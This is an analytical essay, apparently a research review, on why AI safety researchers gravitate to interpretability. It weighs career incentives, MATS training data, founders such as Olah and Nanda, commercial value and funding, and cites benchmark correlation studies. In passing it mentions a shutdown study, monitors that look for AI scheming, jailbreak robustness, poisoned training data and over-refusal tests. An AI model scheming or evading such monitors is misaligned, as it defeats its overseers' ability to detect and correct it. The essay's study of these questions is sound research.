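When the Google DeepMind researchers lost faith in complete reverse engineering, they mostly changed their methods, looking for important problems that suited their existing skills, such as working with a model's internals and running careful experiments. They might have stopped doing safety research if they had cared only about complete reverse engineering, or moved to whichever area looked best, regardless of their background, if they had cared only about the merits of each problem. Researchers' skills can keep them near an area after their original reason for joining it has gone.

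There was also some relabelling, which the team was unusually open about. It says its new approach is something broader than mechanistic interpretability, and that it doesn't much mind what the approach is called. The shutdown study examined only prompts and written reasoning, so it falls outside interpretability as defined here, even though an interpretability team did it. Counting staff by team name would show no change from such a project, but sorting papers by method would show a small decline in interpretability work.

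The limited evidence from 2026 doesn't show a general exit. Researchers had probably started many of that year's conference papers before the announcement, and the published totals don't separate people who changed topic from people who stopped publishing. In February, Korznikov and colleagues were still studying sparse autoencoders, and Goodfire had its largest funding round. Nick Cammarata's October essay came close to reviving the old ambition. The pivot could still serve as a natural experiment if someone followed the same researchers before and after it.

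### Easy problems can be the right ones

Wentworth says that his selection model would work the same way if the easy problems were the right ones. The model explains why easy problems attract and keep people, but it doesn't measure how much those problems matter.

Whether a researcher should choose an easier problem also depends on how much solving it would improve safety. Suppose she has a 1% chance of solving a hard problem worth 100 units of safety, or a 50% chance of solving an easy one worth five. The expected gain is one unit from the hard problem and 2.5 from the easy one, so she should choose the easy one. If the easy problem is worth only one unit, its expected gain falls to 0.5 and she should choose the hard one, though Bob would look equally productive in both cases. Linear probes are an easy method that may matter a lot. Nanda calls them boring but thinks they are nearly ready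 to monitor models for misuse.

A commenter on Wentworth's post compared alignment with the history of language models. Many experts once dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern matchers that avoided the real problem of language, and many academics disliked GPT-2, but making such models larger led to much stronger AI. The commenter thought interpretability might be in a similar position and could turn out to be either the start of something that works or a dead end.

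Wentworth replied that one should ask whether a piece of work will still be relevant once researchers have solved the rest of the problem, and that most mainstream alignment research fails this test. But he largely agreed about interpretability. He thought 90% of the work was poor, usually because of streetlighting, yet he found the area much closer to his idea of a healthy field and didn't think its selection pressures were too bad. He said interpretability would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems of alignment if it had about ten times as much time as seemed to be available.

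## How much do careers, training programmes and founders explain?

People can end up in interpretability without comparing its problems with those of other areas. A student may choose it to learn skills that employers pay for, or she may accept the only place a training programme offers her, with a mentor who works on interpretability.

### The career argument

A commenter on plex's post raised the career explanation, arguing that mechanistic interpretability does more than any other alignment research to turn someone into an ordinary machine learning engineer, with skills that transfer to extremely well-paid jobs. The commenter was quite confident that this attracts a non-trivial fraction of young alignment researchers.

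Unlike the spillover explanation, the career explanation requires only that interpretability research teach transferable skills. Someone who spends a year on sparse autoencoders learns to run experiments on large models, and an employer can value that experience even if the autoencoders turn out to be useless. The disappointing results of 2025 therefore do little to weaken the career explanation, just as a discovery that improved a leading model would do little to support it.

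The commenter also said that Anthropic and Google DeepMind seemed keen to sponsor internships and mentoring in interpretability, supposedly because they already know how to judge such work and expect some recruits to move to capabilities. A sceptic doubted that Google DeepMind supports Neel Nanda's mentoring for this reason. The first commenter replied that the company would still be less happy to let employees spend time on mentoring if machine learning researchers respected the results less. That is easier to believe, but it only explains why a company would allow the mentoring, not why it would pay for an interpretability team.

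Another commenter asked whether the causation runs the other way, with people who decide to work on alignment choosing interpretability because it suits the machine learning skills they already have, rather than to gain those skills. The field's history only partly supports this. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes a community whose members came from outside language research and sometimes from outside machine learning. Many joined because they believed that language models could threaten human survival and that understanding the models would reduce the danger. These newcomers had engineering skills to gain, as the career explanation requires, but the reason they gave for joining was the risk.

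Careers also don't explain why interpretability overtook adversarial robustness, which was the largest area of safety research at the main conferences until 2023. Robustness researchers train and test neural networks too, and machine learning employers have no obvious reason to value their experience less than interpretability experience. Careers can still explain why a student would choose either area over agent foundations.

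### What trainees want and where they go

The best records of new researchers come from MATS, a programme that pairs them with experienced mentors for about three months. It began in late 2021 and has supported more than 500 people, according to *Applying to MATS*. Its surveys cover jobs, skills and pay, but not why people chose their research area, so they provide only indirect evidence about the career explanation.

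Few former participants seem to have used MATS as a route into capabilities research. In 2024, the programme surveyed people from its first four cohorts for *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*. Of the 72 who replied, 78% were doing alignment research and one (1.4%) reported working on capabilities. Two more who replied later also reported capabilities work, which brings the total to three of 74, or 4%. Two of the three described jobs at Anthropic in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model.

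These numbers have two weaknesses as evidence against the career explanation. More than half of the alumni didn't reply, and those who had left safety research may have been less likely to reply. A career-minded researcher also doesn't need to leave safety research, since the safety teams at AI companies are prestigious and can pay well.

Those companies were attractive to trainees. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Drew, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) reports on a cohort of 63 participants. When MATS asked them which organisations should attend its careers fair, their top three were Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. A commenter suspected that people want to join these companies because of the research there, and also choose that research because they want to join. Nanda, who acknowledged his bias as a Google DeepMind employee, thought the preference was reasonable for participants working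 on interpretability, because there were few other places to do the work.

Drew and colleagues also asked mentors to rate how strongly reducing the risk from AI motivated each scholar. The median score was 8 out of 10, and 85% of scholars scored at least 6. A score of 5 meant the scholar might change focus entirely if safety work became too inconvenient. One reader objected that many mentors had themselves chosen to work at AI companies, so they were poor judges of whether that choice showed a lack of commitment.

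A member of the MATS team replied that 63% of the scholars who scored 5 or lower had a mentor at a leading AI company, compared with 27% of those who scored higher. Company mentors may have judged more strictly, or they may have attracted less committed scholars. The reader thought the second explanation much more likely. If that's right, the figures are some of the better evidence that careers influence which mentors people choose. But they cover every research area, so they don't show that interpretability attracted the less committed scholars.

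Immediate pay doesn't seem to have mattered much to MATS alumni. In an earlier survey, 35% said they would have taken part for nothing, and the minimum pay alumni would have accepted averaged $2,160 a month, less than half of the $4,800 that MATS chose to offer. This doesn't rule out a career motive, because people also accept unpaid internships in industries that pay well later. *C8 — Where do MATS alumni go?* found that, of 123 respondents to a 2025 survey, 32 credited MATS with improving their skills and 30 with strengthening their CV. Both benefits would appeal to a career-minded person, but people also need them to get jobs in safety.

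### How MATS reduced interpretability's share

If training programmes determine what people work on, the number of places in each area matters a lot. MATS has published enough to track interpretability's share of places over about a year.

| Cohort | Scholars | Interpretability's share |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 44% |
| Summer 2024 | not given | 35% (planned) |
| Winter 2024–25 | 77 | 23% |

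The first two rows classify the scholars' research and the last classifies their mentors, so the shares aren't perfectly comparable. But the fall is too large for this difference to explain all of it. The number of scholars in interpretability fell from about 28 to 18 while the cohort grew.

MATS did this deliberately, because Drew and colleagues thought mechanistic interpretability was over-represented in the winter cohort and wanted more research on evaluations, scalable oversight and control. They also wrote that, with about 60 scholars in a field of roughly 500 technical researchers, MATS could unintentionally change the field's composition by backing too many mentors of one kind.

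After announcing the cut, MATS said that interpretability still attracted the most interest from both applicants and potential mentors. According to *MATS mentor selection*, by Daniel Filan and Ryan Kidd, interpretability had the most mentor applicants in winter 2024–25, with 24, but MATS accepted only seven of them (29%). It accepted 11 of the 18 who applied in oversight and control (61%) and eight of the 14 in evaluations (57%).

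Interpretability applicants had the lowest acceptance rate, even though half of the 12 advisers who rated the applicants, including Nanda, worked on some kind of interpretability. The ratings weren't the only consideration, because MATS also wanted a varied set of mentors. Still, interpretability applicants would probably have fared better if the field's leaders simply chose people like themselves.

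The applications for summer 2026 suggest that many newcomers hadn't settled on an area. *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, an analysis of that cohort's selection, counts 604 people who applied to at least one of eight interpretability mentors or groups. The 11 mentors or groups in dangerous-capability evaluations drew 699 applicants, and the 13 in control and oversight drew 627. Only about 600 people on the programme's empirical track had reached this stage, so unless many applicants came from other tracks, most must have applied in more than one area.

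If an applicant would accept a place in any of three areas, the mentor who picks her largely decides which one she works in, as the training explanation predicts. But applying widely may be a sensible way to get into a competitive programme, and MATS's *Summer 2025* says there is no limit on the number of applications within a track. The count also leaves out Nanda, who selects his scholars separately, so it understates the demand for interpretability.

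The same analysis gives some evidence about skills. It used a language model's scores of each applicant's research, engineering, mathematics and soft skills to estimate how well each score predicted a place on a mentor's list. For interpretability, an applicant one standard deviation better at mathematics had about three times the odds of making a list, with other scores equal. The same advantage in machine learning engineering raised the odds by only about a quarter, which was no more than it did in control and slightly less than in evaluations.

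Interpretability mentors don't seem to have favoured engineers more than other mentors did. This is slight evidence against the idea that the area is crowded because it suits people who already have engineering skills, and weaker evidence about what scholars learn once they arrive. The estimates are rough because interpretability mentors listed only 41 people. The results are also reported inconsistently. According to the written summary, control mentors marked applicants down for mathematics, but the table shows a slight preference for it.

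### From Distill to a training pipeline

The founder explanation starts with Olah, who coined the term "mechanistic interpretability". According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, he and his colleagues at OpenAI first used it publicly in the Circuits thread, a series of articles about image models that ran in the online journal Distill from March 2020 to April 2021. Olah wanted to distinguish this work from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that most affect a model's answer. Researchers were starting to distrust those methods. One commenter on plex's post gave Distill much of the credit for interpretability's early growth.

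Members of the group then moved to Anthropic, which Olah helped found in 2021, and began studying language models instead. That year they published the first explicit definition of the field, comparing the work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. They described induction heads in 2022.

Nanda connects this group to the training programmes. He co-wrote one of Anthropic's 2022 papers with Olah and several of the company's other founders. That year he also published a popular guide to the field. He wrote tutorials, lists of open problems and TransformerLens, a free software library for examining language models. When MATS asked scholars to rate their technical skills, it used TransformerLens as its example for mechanistic interpretability.

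In November 2023 Nanda began a five-week course for people who wanted him as their MATS mentor. For the first three weeks, the 30 participants watched him do research, attended lectures and read papers, many from Anthropic. They also discussed whether mechanistic interpretability is useful at all. They spent the last two weeks on research projects in pairs, and ten continued with him. Those ten were 16% of the MATS cohort and more than a third of its interpretability scholars.

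This is about as much influence as one mentor could have on a cohort, but it's less clear how many of the ten he brought to interpretability. They had applied to work with him, so most were presumably interested already. His guide or tutorials may have created that interest, or the applicants may have found the area some other way and chosen its best-known mentor.

MATS recommends that applicants improve their technical skills through ARENA, a course where nearly all the final projects in June 2023 were on interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe add that charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, have given millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic interpretability. Student societies at some elite universities discuss mechanistic interpretability over free meals.

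### The researchers who were already there

Language researchers were studying the insides of neural networks by 2016, without help from Olah or MATS. They held the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and it immediately became one of the most popular workshops at Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conferences. By 2020 interpretability had its own track at the association's main conference. Founders in the alignment community can therefore explain, at most, why so many people concerned about AI risk study language models' internals and why they do it in a particular way.

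The two groups barely knew each other. Until mid-2023, mechanistic researchers mostly shared their work on forums and in chat groups, and many in the older community did not know they existed. When the mechanistic researchers began publishing at conferences, language researchers complained that the newcomers were reinventing old methods. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes the same clash and gives the mechanistic researchers' reply that detailed accounts of mechanisms provide deeper insight into a model's behaviour.

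The history of sparse methods suggests how much a prominent group can influence what others study. Language researchers had published work on sparse encoding by 2018. Anthropic published promising results with sparse autoencoders in 2023, and Saphra and Wiegreffe list about a dozen follow-up works from the next year or so, including some from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The comparison is imperfect because the language models of 2023 were much more capable and interesting than those of 2018. But the follow-up began after Anthropic's paper, and Anthropic already had an audience that read its work closely.

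Some of the growth also comes from researchers renaming their work. Saphra and Wiegreffe say many researchers from the older tradition began to call their work mechanistic to show that they were part of the same discussion, and because students need supervisors and funders need people to fund. *Unboxing the Black Box* partly disagrees, saying academics haven't broadly adopted the term. If Saphra and Wiegreffe are right, the growth in papers that use the word would overstate how many people changed what they do.

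### Anthropic's share of company research

The founders' influence is easiest to see in the papers from AI companies. Anthropic wrote about two-thirds of the companies' interpretability papers, though the count of 12 for Anthropic may be out of date. Delaney and colleagues give two totals, and the lower one, 17, may come from an earlier version of their study, which they corrected because it missed some papers.

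If Anthropic's count of 12 is correct, the other two companies wrote five to seven interpretability papers between them, fewer than the ten on robustness from all three companies. Interpretability therefore probably ranks second among company papers because of Anthropic. With only three companies, though, nobody can separate the effect of a founder from everything else that makes Anthropic different.

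### Why academics can join cheaply

Founders and mentoring programmes explain less of the interpretability research at universities, which seem to produce most of the conference papers. Delaney and colleagues think academia may be particularly well suited to mechanistic interpretability. Researchers can improve its methods without the largest models, which universities often can't afford to use, and the work fits easily into papers. A doctoral student can explain one behaviour of a small public model and submit the result to a conference that already accepts such work, without joining the alignment community or even agreeing with it.

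An academic at the University of Melbourne made a similar point in a 2023 comment on Hobbhahn and Chan's post about publication. Some of his colleagues published many papers that alignment researchers might call capabilities work. He thought that if he persuaded them to try interpretability, they would do it because it was interesting or likely to bring status, and would drift towards work useful for both safety and capabilities. He still considered this an improvement on what they were doing. His prediction combines the career explanation with spillover, but does not involve company funding.

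### What started the growth and what kept it going

The order of events supports the founder explanation better than the career explanation. Olah's group named the field in 2020 and turned to language models in 2021, MATS began late that year, and Nanda's guide followed in 2022. In 2023, interpretability became the largest area of safety research at the main conferences. Machine learning engineers were already well paid before any of this, so pay alone can't explain why the area grew when it did. But language models were also improving quickly over the same years, and they had already drawn the older community into similar research.

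If founders and courses started the growth, it should have appeared first among people who had contact with them. The early forum posts and chat groups fit that pattern, but people worried about AI risk would have gathered there anyway. Better evidence would be that people took up interpretability soon after a course or tool reached their university, while similar people elsewhere did not. For careers, the equivalent evidence would be statements early researchers made at the time that they had considered another area and picked interpretability for the job prospects.

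If these causes only sustained the growth, newcomers would have been choosing interpretability before the courses existed, and the courses would mainly have helped them stay. If a programme cut its places, applicants would then go to other programmes or independent research, and the size of the area would change little. MATS cut its places in 2024, and hundreds of people were still applying to its interpretability mentors two years later. This suggests that interest no longer depends on how many places MATS provides, although many of those applicants may have learned about the area from materials that Nanda and others wrote years earlier.

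Saphra and Wiegreffe think that if the alignment community turned against mechanistic interpretability, many researchers might leave and some of the generous funding could disappear, but others would probably carry on. Language researchers would be the most likely to stay, because they were doing this work before the money arrived.

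## Do commercially useful areas attract more work, and do non-commercial funders choose differently?

If commercial value makes a research area grow, the most commercially useful areas should be the largest, and companies should favour them more than universities and charities do. Existing data allow a rough check of both predictions, and they provide much stronger evidence that commercial value attracts work on human feedback than that it attracts work on interpretability.

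### Six areas side by side

The usefulness ratings below follow Delaney and colleagues. Nobody seems to have measured speed of feedback across areas, so the feedback column gives reasons instead of measurements. The percentages are shares of the 80 company papers and the 2,328 conference papers.

| Area | Commercial usefulness | Speed of feedback | Company papers | Conference papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
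| Human feedback | High: RLHF makes chatbots much more helpful | Fast for RLHF, since raters judge each answer; perhaps months for debate | 39% | 27% |
| Interpretability | Indirect: understanding models may lead to better designs | Fast, but early results can mislead | 24% | 28% |
| Robustness | Fairly high: customers can use a reliable model in riskier settings | Fast: an attack works or it fails | 13% | 13% |
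| Evaluations | Moderate: tests can suggest how to improve a model | Fast to run, slow to show whether a score predicts harm | 11% | 2% |
| Multi-agent safety | Low so far, but rising as companies deploy more agents | Fairly fast in simulations | 0% | 2% |
| Agent foundations | Low: little use for near-future systems | Slow | At most 3% | 1% |

The 2% for evaluations covers only tests for dangerous capabilities, and adding red-teaming would raise it to 15%. The 3% for agent foundations is for a wider category, "safety by design", which includes attempts to build AI systems with mathematical proofs of safety.

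The more commercially useful areas tend to be larger, but the strength of the correlation depends on how interpretability is ranked. If it ranks fourth for usefulness, behind human feedback, robustness and evaluations, the rank correlation between usefulness and the number of conference papers is 0.66, where 1 would mean that the two orders match exactly. If it ranks second, the correlation is 0.94. Delaney and colleagues call interpretability's benefits indirect but possibly large, which could justify either rank. This comparison of six areas therefore can't settle whether commercial value explains interpretability's size.

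This evidence can't separate commercial value from tractability either, because the most commercially useful areas mostly have quick feedback too. Multi-agent safety, which studies the risks when AI systems interact, is a partial exception. Simulated games between agents give quick scores, yet the area is tiny. Delaney and colleagues suggest a commercial reason: when several companies' systems cause an accident together, blame may be unclear, so no company has much reason to prevent it. But their count also misses some relevant work. Google DeepMind has a game theory and multi-agent team and built Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation between agents, but doesn't describe this as safety research.

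Unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, is another case that the tractability explanation doesn't fit well. More than a thousand teams entered a Google DeepMind competition for new unlearning methods, so a clear problem with a score can evidently attract many people. But Arb Research estimates that only 10 to 50 full-time-equivalent staff worked on unlearning in 2025. Many of the entrants may not have intended to work on safety, and those who did would have needed funding.

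### How human feedback became a product method

A language model trained only to predict text may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training data. RLHF corrects this in three steps. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and further training makes the language model more likely to give answers that the second model scores highly.

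Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and four colleagues published the basic method of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in 2017, as a way to give an AI system goals that are hard to write as a formula. Researchers developed it for safety, but a model that does what people want is also a better product. According to Delaney and colleagues, RLHF makes chatbots less likely to offend users, which protects a company's reputation, and less likely to produce text that may be illegal.

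One training run can provide all of these benefits, so outsiders can't easily divide its cost between safety and product development. A company would have paid for much of this work even if nobody there had worried about advanced AI. Interpretability has had no comparable success with products.

Human feedback also allows a narrower comparison, because some of its methods are much less useful to companies than RLHF. In iterated distillation and amplification, for example, a person works with many copies of a trusted AI system, and researchers train a stronger system to imitate the team, then repeat. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to neglect speculative methods such as this one and debate. The conferences also accepted far fewer papers on scalable oversight than on alignment training.

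Researchers in both groups want AI systems to do what people intend, so differences in aim explain less of this gap than they would explain of a gap between RLHF and agent foundations. But RLHF is also easier to test, and most of the conference authors don't work for the companies, so the gap could be due to tractability as well as money.

### What safety benchmarks measure

Ren, Basart and colleagues (*Safetywashing*, 2024) measured how closely safety scores follow general capabilities. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, including mathematics and general knowledge, and calculated a single capabilities score for each model from the dimension that explained most of the variation (about 71%). They then checked whether the models ranked in the same order on common safety benchmarks.

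In the table, 100% would mean the two rankings match, and a negative figure means that more capable models tend to look less safe. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

| Area | Benchmark | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | MT-Bench | 79% |
| Human preferences | Chatbot Arena | 62% |
| Scalable oversight | QuALITY | 89% |
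| Scalable oversight | GPQA | 78% |
| Robustness to misleading text | ANLI | 82% |
| Robustness to jailbreaks | Three types of attack | −28% to −43% |
| Withholding weapons knowledge | WMDP, three subjects | −81% to −88% |

Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they tested largely measure capabilities. They use the term "safetywashing" for presenting a gain in capabilities as progress on safety. A company could do this by training a larger model and reporting its better score on one of these benchmarks.

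These correlations show that capable models do well on the benchmarks, not that safety research makes models capable. The distinction matters most for scalable oversight. Oversight researchers use GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, to test whether a person who doesn't know the answer can supervise a model that might. The model's score doesn't measure how well that supervision works. The preference results are more informative, because Chatbot Arena's users vote for the answer they like better and people like competent answers.

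Ren and colleagues give no figure for interpretability because they left out transparency, which had no well-established benchmarks. Their study therefore supports the view that human feedback is close to capabilities research, but it doesn't show whether interpretability is closer or further away than human feedback.

The jailbreak results also show that an area can be large even when performance in it doesn't improve with capabilities. More capable models were, if anything, slightly easier to jailbreak, yet adversarial robustness and red-teaming together account for a quarter of the conference papers. A company has good reason to want a chatbot that resists attack, even if that doesn't make the chatbot more capable.

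Later studies broadly support the warning but make it harder to apply to whole areas. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Several kinds of safety benchmark, including those for ethics and bias, correlated more strongly with capability tests than with other benchmarks of the same kind. The exceptions were benchmarks that test whether models refuse harmful requests and whether they refuse too much. Models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other, as one would expect if the tests measure caution.

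How close an area looks to capabilities research can depend as much on the choice of metric as on the subject. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, in which a model decides whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. Across 20 models, the score's correlation with general knowledge was 0.71 when it counted success on both safe and unsafe records, but 0.16 when it counted only the safe ones.

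*PropensityBench* (2025) found only a weak relationship between a model's general capability and its tendency to behave dangerously. It measured capability by Elo rating on LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena. Ren and colleagues had tested the same leaderboard as an alignment benchmark, so the same votes have been used to measure both alignment and capability. This is a clear example of how human feedback overlaps with product quality.

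### Inside and outside the companies

If commercial usefulness attracts research, companies should devote a larger share of their papers than other researchers do to the areas they find most useful. Human feedback fits this prediction, making up 39% of the company papers and 27% of the conference papers, but interpretability makes up 24% and 28%. Commercial incentives to study interpretability should have made its share higher at the companies, unless the companies withheld much of their work or the incentives were equally strong at universities.

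With only 80 company papers, interpretability's four-point gap could easily be chance. The 12-point gap for human feedback is less likely to be chance, but it depends on how people sort the papers. The companies' interpretability category is narrower than the conferences', and three company papers outside it are about honesty, an area where some methods read a model's internal activity. Counting all three as interpretability would raise its share at the companies to 27.5%, almost the same as at the conferences.

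The ratio between the two areas is a fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on how either count treats red-teaming or other topics. The companies published 1.6 papers on human feedback for every paper on interpretability, while the conferences accepted 0.95. Moving the honesty papers reduces the company ratio to 1.4. Removing the difference would require moving seven papers from human feedback to interpretability. Seven would be a lot of mistakes in a set of 31, but that many papers could be borderline.

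A bigger problem is that the company papers are from 2022 to mid-2024, whereas three-quarters of the conference papers are from 2025 and 2026. RLHF was newer and more fashionable in the earlier period, so comparing the same years might show a smaller difference. The conferences accepted 519 safety papers from 2022 to 2024, but the published totals for each area combine all years. The group behind the classification has released its data, so separating the totals by year would be fairly easy.

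Some papers are in both the company count and the conference count. Google DeepMind researchers contributed to 107 of the conference papers, OpenAI researchers to 74 and Anthropic researchers to 51, which makes at most 232 papers, or 10%. If those papers had the same mix of topics as the company count, removing them would leave interpretability with 29% of the conference papers and human feedback with 25%. The overlap probably makes companies and other researchers look slightly more alike than they are.

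Even a real difference could have causes other than the profit motive. Companies have the large models and paid raters that RLHF needs, while universities can do interpretability more cheaply. Managers may also have less control over research topics than is assumed in the comparison. Arb Research quotes Sam Altman saying of OpenAI's researchers that "they're going to work on what they're going to work on".

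Arb Research lists interpretability teams at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but none at Meta or xAI, where it estimates that safety teams are a smaller share of staff. If interpretability were a promising way to build stronger models, Meta and xAI should want it as much as their rivals do. The pattern better fits the explanation that companies fund interpretability because they care about safety or their reputation than that they expect it to produce stronger models. However, Arb Research's lists are brief, and Meta and xAI may do similar work under another name.

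### What charities and governments pay for

Charities that specialise in AI safety pay for only a small part of the published research. Of the 2,328 conference papers, 120 credit Open Philanthropy and ten credit the next charity, the Long-Term Future Fund. Of the 954 papers from 2026 that could be checked, the classification linked only 150 (16%) to a safety organisation or funder on its list, which includes the main AI companies. For 2019, it linked five of nine.

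Some of the remaining authors may have support from government science agencies or from businesses that aren't on the list. But what Anthropic's managers or Open Philanthropy's grant-makers want can't directly explain most of this work. Their preferences could affect it only through jobs, tools and examples that other researchers copy.

The 120 acknowledgments don't show how much Open Philanthropy spent on each area. Arb Research provides partial evidence by listing funders and estimating staff. It lists only charitable funders for research on models' values, emergent misalignment, and strange failures in language models, and none of these areas has more than about 50 full-time-equivalent staff. Iterative alignment, which "most of the industry" funds, has more than 500. But company funding doesn't guarantee a large staff. Defences against poisoned training data have only 5 to 20 staff despite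 support from Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Governments have made some clearly different choices. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million to a programme on AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees. Delaney and colleagues expect that kind of research to do little for companies' products soon, and they found only two company papers in the safety-by-design category.

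The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, runs the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems that don't attempt harmful actions and on stopping those that do. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the project's total funding at £27 million. That figure doesn't show how much went to interpretability, but UK AISI says it deliberately chose areas that it thinks the safety community underrates. UK AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience* describes a separate programme for protecting infrastructure and public services, which gave 20 projects up to £200,000 each, or at most £4 million in total.

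The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, made similar choices. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 grants worth more than $5 million in total, following calls for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, agent evaluation and synthetic content. One grant went to Apollo Research for "black box" monitors, which look for scheming without examining a model's internals. If AI companies wanted outsiders to do interpretability research for them, this fund would have been an obvious place to ask for it, though they may prefer to keep such work in-house.

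A charity that thinks interpretability is the best area may still fund something else if it expects Anthropic and Google DeepMind to pay for interpretability anyway. Delaney and colleagues wrote their study partly to help funders avoid duplicating companies' work. The spillover explanation predicts that a smaller share of charitable funding will go to interpretability, but the same would happen if charities were sensibly filling gaps left by companies. A large share would be more informative, since it would show that funders with no product to sell valued the area even though companies were already paying for it.

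### Ties between charities and AI companies

Even that evidence would be weaker if the charities weren't independent of the companies, and some have close ties to them. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects* (Cummings, 2026) reports that OpenAI committed about £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, roughly a fifth of the total, and that Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also contributed. Grantmakers may also share friends and beliefs with company researchers, even where the companies provide no funding.

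Charities can also fund capabilities research by accident, which could help a commercially useful area grow. Ren and colleagues think some researchers describe ordinary capabilities work as safety to appeal to grant-makers, and that people tend to accept anything from a famous safety team as safety research.

Such ties make agreement between charities and companies hard to interpret. If both favour interpretability, they may have reached the same judgement separately, or one may have persuaded the other. Disagreement is easier to interpret, because a tie to a company gives a charity no obvious reason to fund what the company neglects. For example, the Cooperative AI Foundation supports work on multi-agent safety, an area in which Delaney and colleagues found no company papers. When they wrote, the foundation's board included Amodei and Google DeepMind's Allan Dafoe.

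## How have other sciences measured why researchers choose their topics?

Interpretability may have grown because funders paid for it, or funders may have paid for it because it already had good researchers. Economists who study science face this problem in every field. They often look for an event that changed one influence on researchers, such as money or the presence of a leader, for reasons unrelated to how promising the topic was. If researchers' choices then change, the event is probably the cause. Most of these studies are about biology and medicine, so their numbers may not apply to AI, but alignment researchers could borrow the methods.

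### The price of a new topic

In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) estimated how much money it takes to get a scientist to change topic, using funding calls from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Scientists usually propose their own projects to the NIH, but it also issues calls for work on narrow subjects, such as brain tumours in children, and typically sets aside $2 million to $3 million for each.

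Myers compared each scientist's earlier papers with each call, using an algorithm that scores two texts as similar when both make heavy use of the same rare terms. Scientists applied in about one in 1,800 of the 20.2 million pairs of a scientist and a call. The cost of moving is the extra money that a call far from a scientist's usual work has to offer to be as attractive as a close one. Myers could work it out by comparing how much closeness raised the chance of an application with how much money did.

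How similar a scientist's work was to a call mattered far more. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that the effect on scientists in the top percentile of similarity was roughly 100 times the effect at the 80th percentile. *Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019) estimates that a scientist would expect about $4 million to change topic by 30%, more than the NIH awards under any of its common grants.

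It takes a lot of funding to get researchers to change topics, even when the change looks trivial to an outsider. In Myers's illustration, a virologist has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. An average next project would be something like a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV, while a dengue vaccine would be somewhat closer to the Zika work. The virologist would need about four times as much expected funding to choose the HIV-relative vaccine over the dengue vaccine.

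The main weakness is that the NIH doesn't choose its topics at random. Staff told Myers that they use calls to fill gaps where the NIH has no active grants, and scientists may have neglected those subjects because they find them dull or unpromising. If so, part of the $4 million pays scientists to accept an unattractive topic, rather than to go through the trouble of switching. Biomedical scientists also own specialised pieces of equipment that often cost more than $100,000 each. An interpretability researcher who moves to scalable oversight can keep most of her tools, so it probably takes less money to get researchers to switch topics within AI.

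Myers also compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. Winners published more than losers and wrote papers closer to the subject of the call, but Myers reports that both effects faded after four to five years. Unlike a grant, a job at an AI company has no set end date, so it might keep someone on a topic for longer.

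The spillover explanation depends on researchers choosing better-funded topics, and a study like this could test whether they do. It would need funding calls that offered different sums for different areas of alignment, and the earlier papers of everyone who might have applied, including those who didn't. But it wouldn't show why the funder offered the money. It would also miss most students, who have few earlier papers to compare with a call. This gap is serious because, if established researchers rarely change topics for money, companies would enlarge an area mainly by attracting people who haven't specialised yet.

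Hegde and Sampat (2015) studied who influences the funder. As Myers describes their findings, diseases that Congress mentions in its annual budget bills often reappear in the NIH's calls, and lobbying by disease groups strongly influences which diseases Congress mentions. This is the nearest medical equivalent to the worry that AI companies shape what charities and governments fund.

Someone could check that worry by comparing a fund's list of topics before and after an AI company started to contribute, but a change would be hard to interpret. Disease groups lobbied more for illnesses that did more harm and offered better scientific opportunities, so they were partly asking for research that experts might have wanted anyway. An AI company that pressed a charity to fund interpretability might be doing the same.

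### Lower pay for better work

People reveal something about their preferences when they turn down money. If scientists enjoy research for its own sake, they should accept lower pay from an employer that lets them do more of it. But a simple comparison of salaries can hide this tradeoff, because the best scientists tend to get both more money and more freedom.

Suppose Ana, a very able researcher, has two offers at $135,000 that let her pursue her own research and one at $150,000 that doesn't. Ben, who is less able, has one offer at $90,000 with that freedom and two at $100,000 without it. The average offer is $120,000 with freedom and about $117,000 without, so freedom seems to come with slightly higher pay. But Ana would earn $15,000 less by choosing it, and Ben would earn $10,000 less.

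Stern (2004) avoided this mistake in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* by comparing the job offers that each biologist in his sample received when finishing postdoctoral research. For a given biologist, the offers with more science paid less, even when he left out academic jobs. The result depended on comparing each biologist's offers only with one another, as the example of Ana and Ben would suggest.

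Two offers can also differ in location, colleagues or job security, and people who receive several offers aren't typical. The most awkward problem in applying this method to interpretability is that a biologist may accept less money now because publications will lead to a better job later, so a career motive can look exactly like love of science.

With similar data on alignment researchers, someone could compare the pay each person was offered for interpretability and for capabilities work. If people regularly gave up money to do interpretability, immediate pay couldn't be what attracted them. Ruling out the career explanation too would require tracking their earnings for some years. The study would also need data on the offers they rejected, including any company shares, whose value is hard to estimate. The MATS survey on the lowest pay that alumni would have accepted is a much cruder version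 of this test, because alumni gave a hypothetical wage and didn't have to choose between topics.

### Research that pays off sooner

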